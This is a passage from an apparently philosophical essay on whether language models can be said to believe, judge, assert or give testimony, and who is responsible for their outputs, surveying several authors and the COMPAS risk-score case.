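Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Since the questions were about Robin, the results don't show whether a model believes its own conclusions. But they fit the reversed order well. The humanoids would learn to say only what they believed because others would otherwise stop trusting them, and they might never describe the rule. The models could describe the rule but did not apply it consistently.

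### Choosing the right word

A writer who wants to describe a model accurately can choose among several words that require different evidence.

| Wording | What it implies | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is that the bridge is closed | Nothing about beliefs | The answer itself |
| The model believes that the bridge is closed | It has a state that guides what it does when the bridge matters | Similar answers to differently worded questions, and choices that fit them |
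| The model concludes that the bridge is closed | It reached the answer from the information or reasoning it had | Relevant changes to that information or reasoning change the answer |
| The model judges that the bridge is closed | It formed the belief in light of its beliefs about the evidence | The evidence for "believes", and a change in its assessment that changes the conclusion while the evidence stays the same |
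| The model asserts that the bridge is closed | It puts the claim forward as true and, on many accounts, is answerable for it | A record of defending and withdrawing claims, and an argument that this is enough |

People often use "concludes" for whatever comes at the end of a text. A writer who means only this can say the answer *ends* with the claim. It also helps to say what the belief belongs to, since "the model believes in the aether" would be misleading if only a character it was playing believed in it. And a model that makes good judgements about witnesses and bridges may not make good ones about medical trials, so a writer should say what kind of evidence the tests covered.

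### Whether a model can assert anything

Evidence about belief and judgement does not settle whether a system can be said to assert things. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take the idea of chatbot assertion seriously. First, being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for, and people use them because they often are informative. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, since a false sentence is an error in a factual answer but no cause for concern in a story that a user requested. Third, chatbots can defend, explain and withdraw their claims far better than a clock or a recorded message can.

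Williams and Bayne also describe four objections to the view that chatbots can make assertions: chatbots may not understand what they write, may lack beliefs and intentions, may not keep track of what their listeners think, and may not be subject to the norms of assertion. The experiments on belief weaken the claim that chatbots lack beliefs, at least for capable models, but do not show that models have the intentions that assertion may require.

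Butlin and Viebahn develop the fourth objection by arguing that a system can assert only if its listeners can *sanction* it. The listeners have to keep track of its credibility, the system has to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility has to be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It meets the first two conditions but still does not seem to assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn think the same may be true of some chatbots, because there is little reason to believe that they are conscious or care about anything.

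A chatbot might instead speak for somebody else. In one of Nickel's examples, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he, not she, is responsible for her request. Williams and Bayne object that such cases normally have a clear candidate for the person being spoken for. It would be hard to name anyone who meant to tell Frankish that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Williams and Bayne prefer to call what chatbots do *proto-assertion*, an idea based on how people develop the ability to assert, and they treat chatbots as borderline cases.

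Cappelen and Dever suggest changing the theory of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they list rules that philosophers have proposed, such as asserting only what is true, only what one has warrant for, or only what one knows. They recommend setting aside the features of these theories that are specific to human beings until the notion of assertion fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to develop the new theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, which Cappelen and Dever have not done. Without such a theory, "states" is a safer word than "asserts" for most purposes.

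### When people may rely on what a machine states

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's output can justify a belief only if people take responsibility for that output. They start from Brandom's view that anyone who makes a claim becomes responsible for justifying it. They add that machines can't be responsible for anything, as most writers on AI ethics agree. If so, machines can't make claims or give testimony, and their outputs don't give anyone a reason to believe anything unless somebody vouches for them.

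Brandom, Sparrow and Flenady accept that machines can be reliable. Brandom allows that people can infer from a trained parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell's response. But a human witness makes a claim for which others can demand reasons. Sparrow and Flenady think someone can vouch for a machine after seeing that it is reliable over time, even if she can't fully explain how it works, provided her peers trust her judgement. If people later dispute the machine's output, she can't pass the responsibility to the machine.

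Defenders of machine speech can reply that a speaker's beliefs and intentions may make no difference to how listeners gain knowledge from what they hear. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) allows that a model's speech may be only "quasi-assertion" if the model lacks these attitudes, but gives the example of an airport announcement, which seems to inform passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it.

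Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the airport vouches for both announcements, so passengers are relying on the airport. Their view is harder to defend when nobody vouches for the machine. Suppose a woman finds an unlabelled thermometer in a shed, and it reads 0 degrees in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. She has good reason to believe its readings. Sparrow and Flenady could say that she has vouched for it herself, but then their requirement would mean little more than that people are responsible for what they choose to rely on. Footprints are also evidence that someone walked past, although nobody vouches for them.

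Sparrow and Flenady say that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them, which seems too strong. But they are right that a responsible speaker gives listeners an additional reason to believe a claim. If a surveyor tells a driver that a bridge is safe, his willingness to answer for the claim is part of her reason to believe him. She can't rely on a model in this way, so she needs evidence that it is usually right about bridges, or someone who has that evidence and will answer for its claims.

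Leighton similarly thinks that a model's statements can work as commitments in a conversation, but that the commitments belong to people. Developers are responsible for how they train the model, deployers for where they use it, and users for how far they rely on it. None of this depends on whether the model judges, since people can responsibly vouch for a thermometer, which does not judge, and nobody may be willing to vouch for a model that does.

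### What a machine ought to believe

Ma and Valton ask whether norms of belief apply to machines. One possible norm is that a belief needs stronger evidence when more depends on it. In their example, a first test gives one patient a 75 per cent probability of having prostate cancer and another the same probability of having flu. A diagnostic program could reasonably stop there for flu but should require a scan and a biopsy for cancer. Similarly, a lost driver should be more careful when a wrong road would delay her by two hours.

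Ma and Valton consider whether a machine can wrong people merely by what it believes about them. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours. It gave a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted third. Ma and Valton disagree with each other about whether Borden's score would have wronged her if nobody had seen it or acted on it.

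Some norms apply to a system that has beliefs but does not judge. A belief can be false, poorly supported or unfair however it arose, so people can criticise COMPAS's scores without deciding whether COMPAS judges. But Ma and Valton are mainly interested in norms about what a believer should do, such as wait for better evidence. A system without judgement can behave as such a norm requires, as when designers program it to ask for a biopsy before diagnosing cancer. But it can't follow the norm by recognising that its evidence is too weak, so in practice the designers have to follow the norm for it.

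Ma and Valton think that, for now, designers and deployers are generally responsible for a machine's beliefs. But they suggest that future machines might be more responsible for their beliefs than people are for theirs. People can plead that their memory and time are limited and that they don't choose what they believe. A machine with far more memory and speed would have less of an excuse, and one that could delete information from its memory might have more control over its beliefs.

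It is doubtful that we should expect better of a machine because it can delete its beliefs. Someone who could erase any finding she disliked would have more control over her beliefs, but using this power would make her a worse judge, because her conclusions would depend on her wishes rather than the evidence. It would be more reasonable to expect better of a machine that could notice when a belief rested on bad evidence and give it up for that reason. Such a machine would be forming judgements. People could then improve its beliefs by pointing out weaknesses in its evidence, even if they did not think it deserved blame for missing them.
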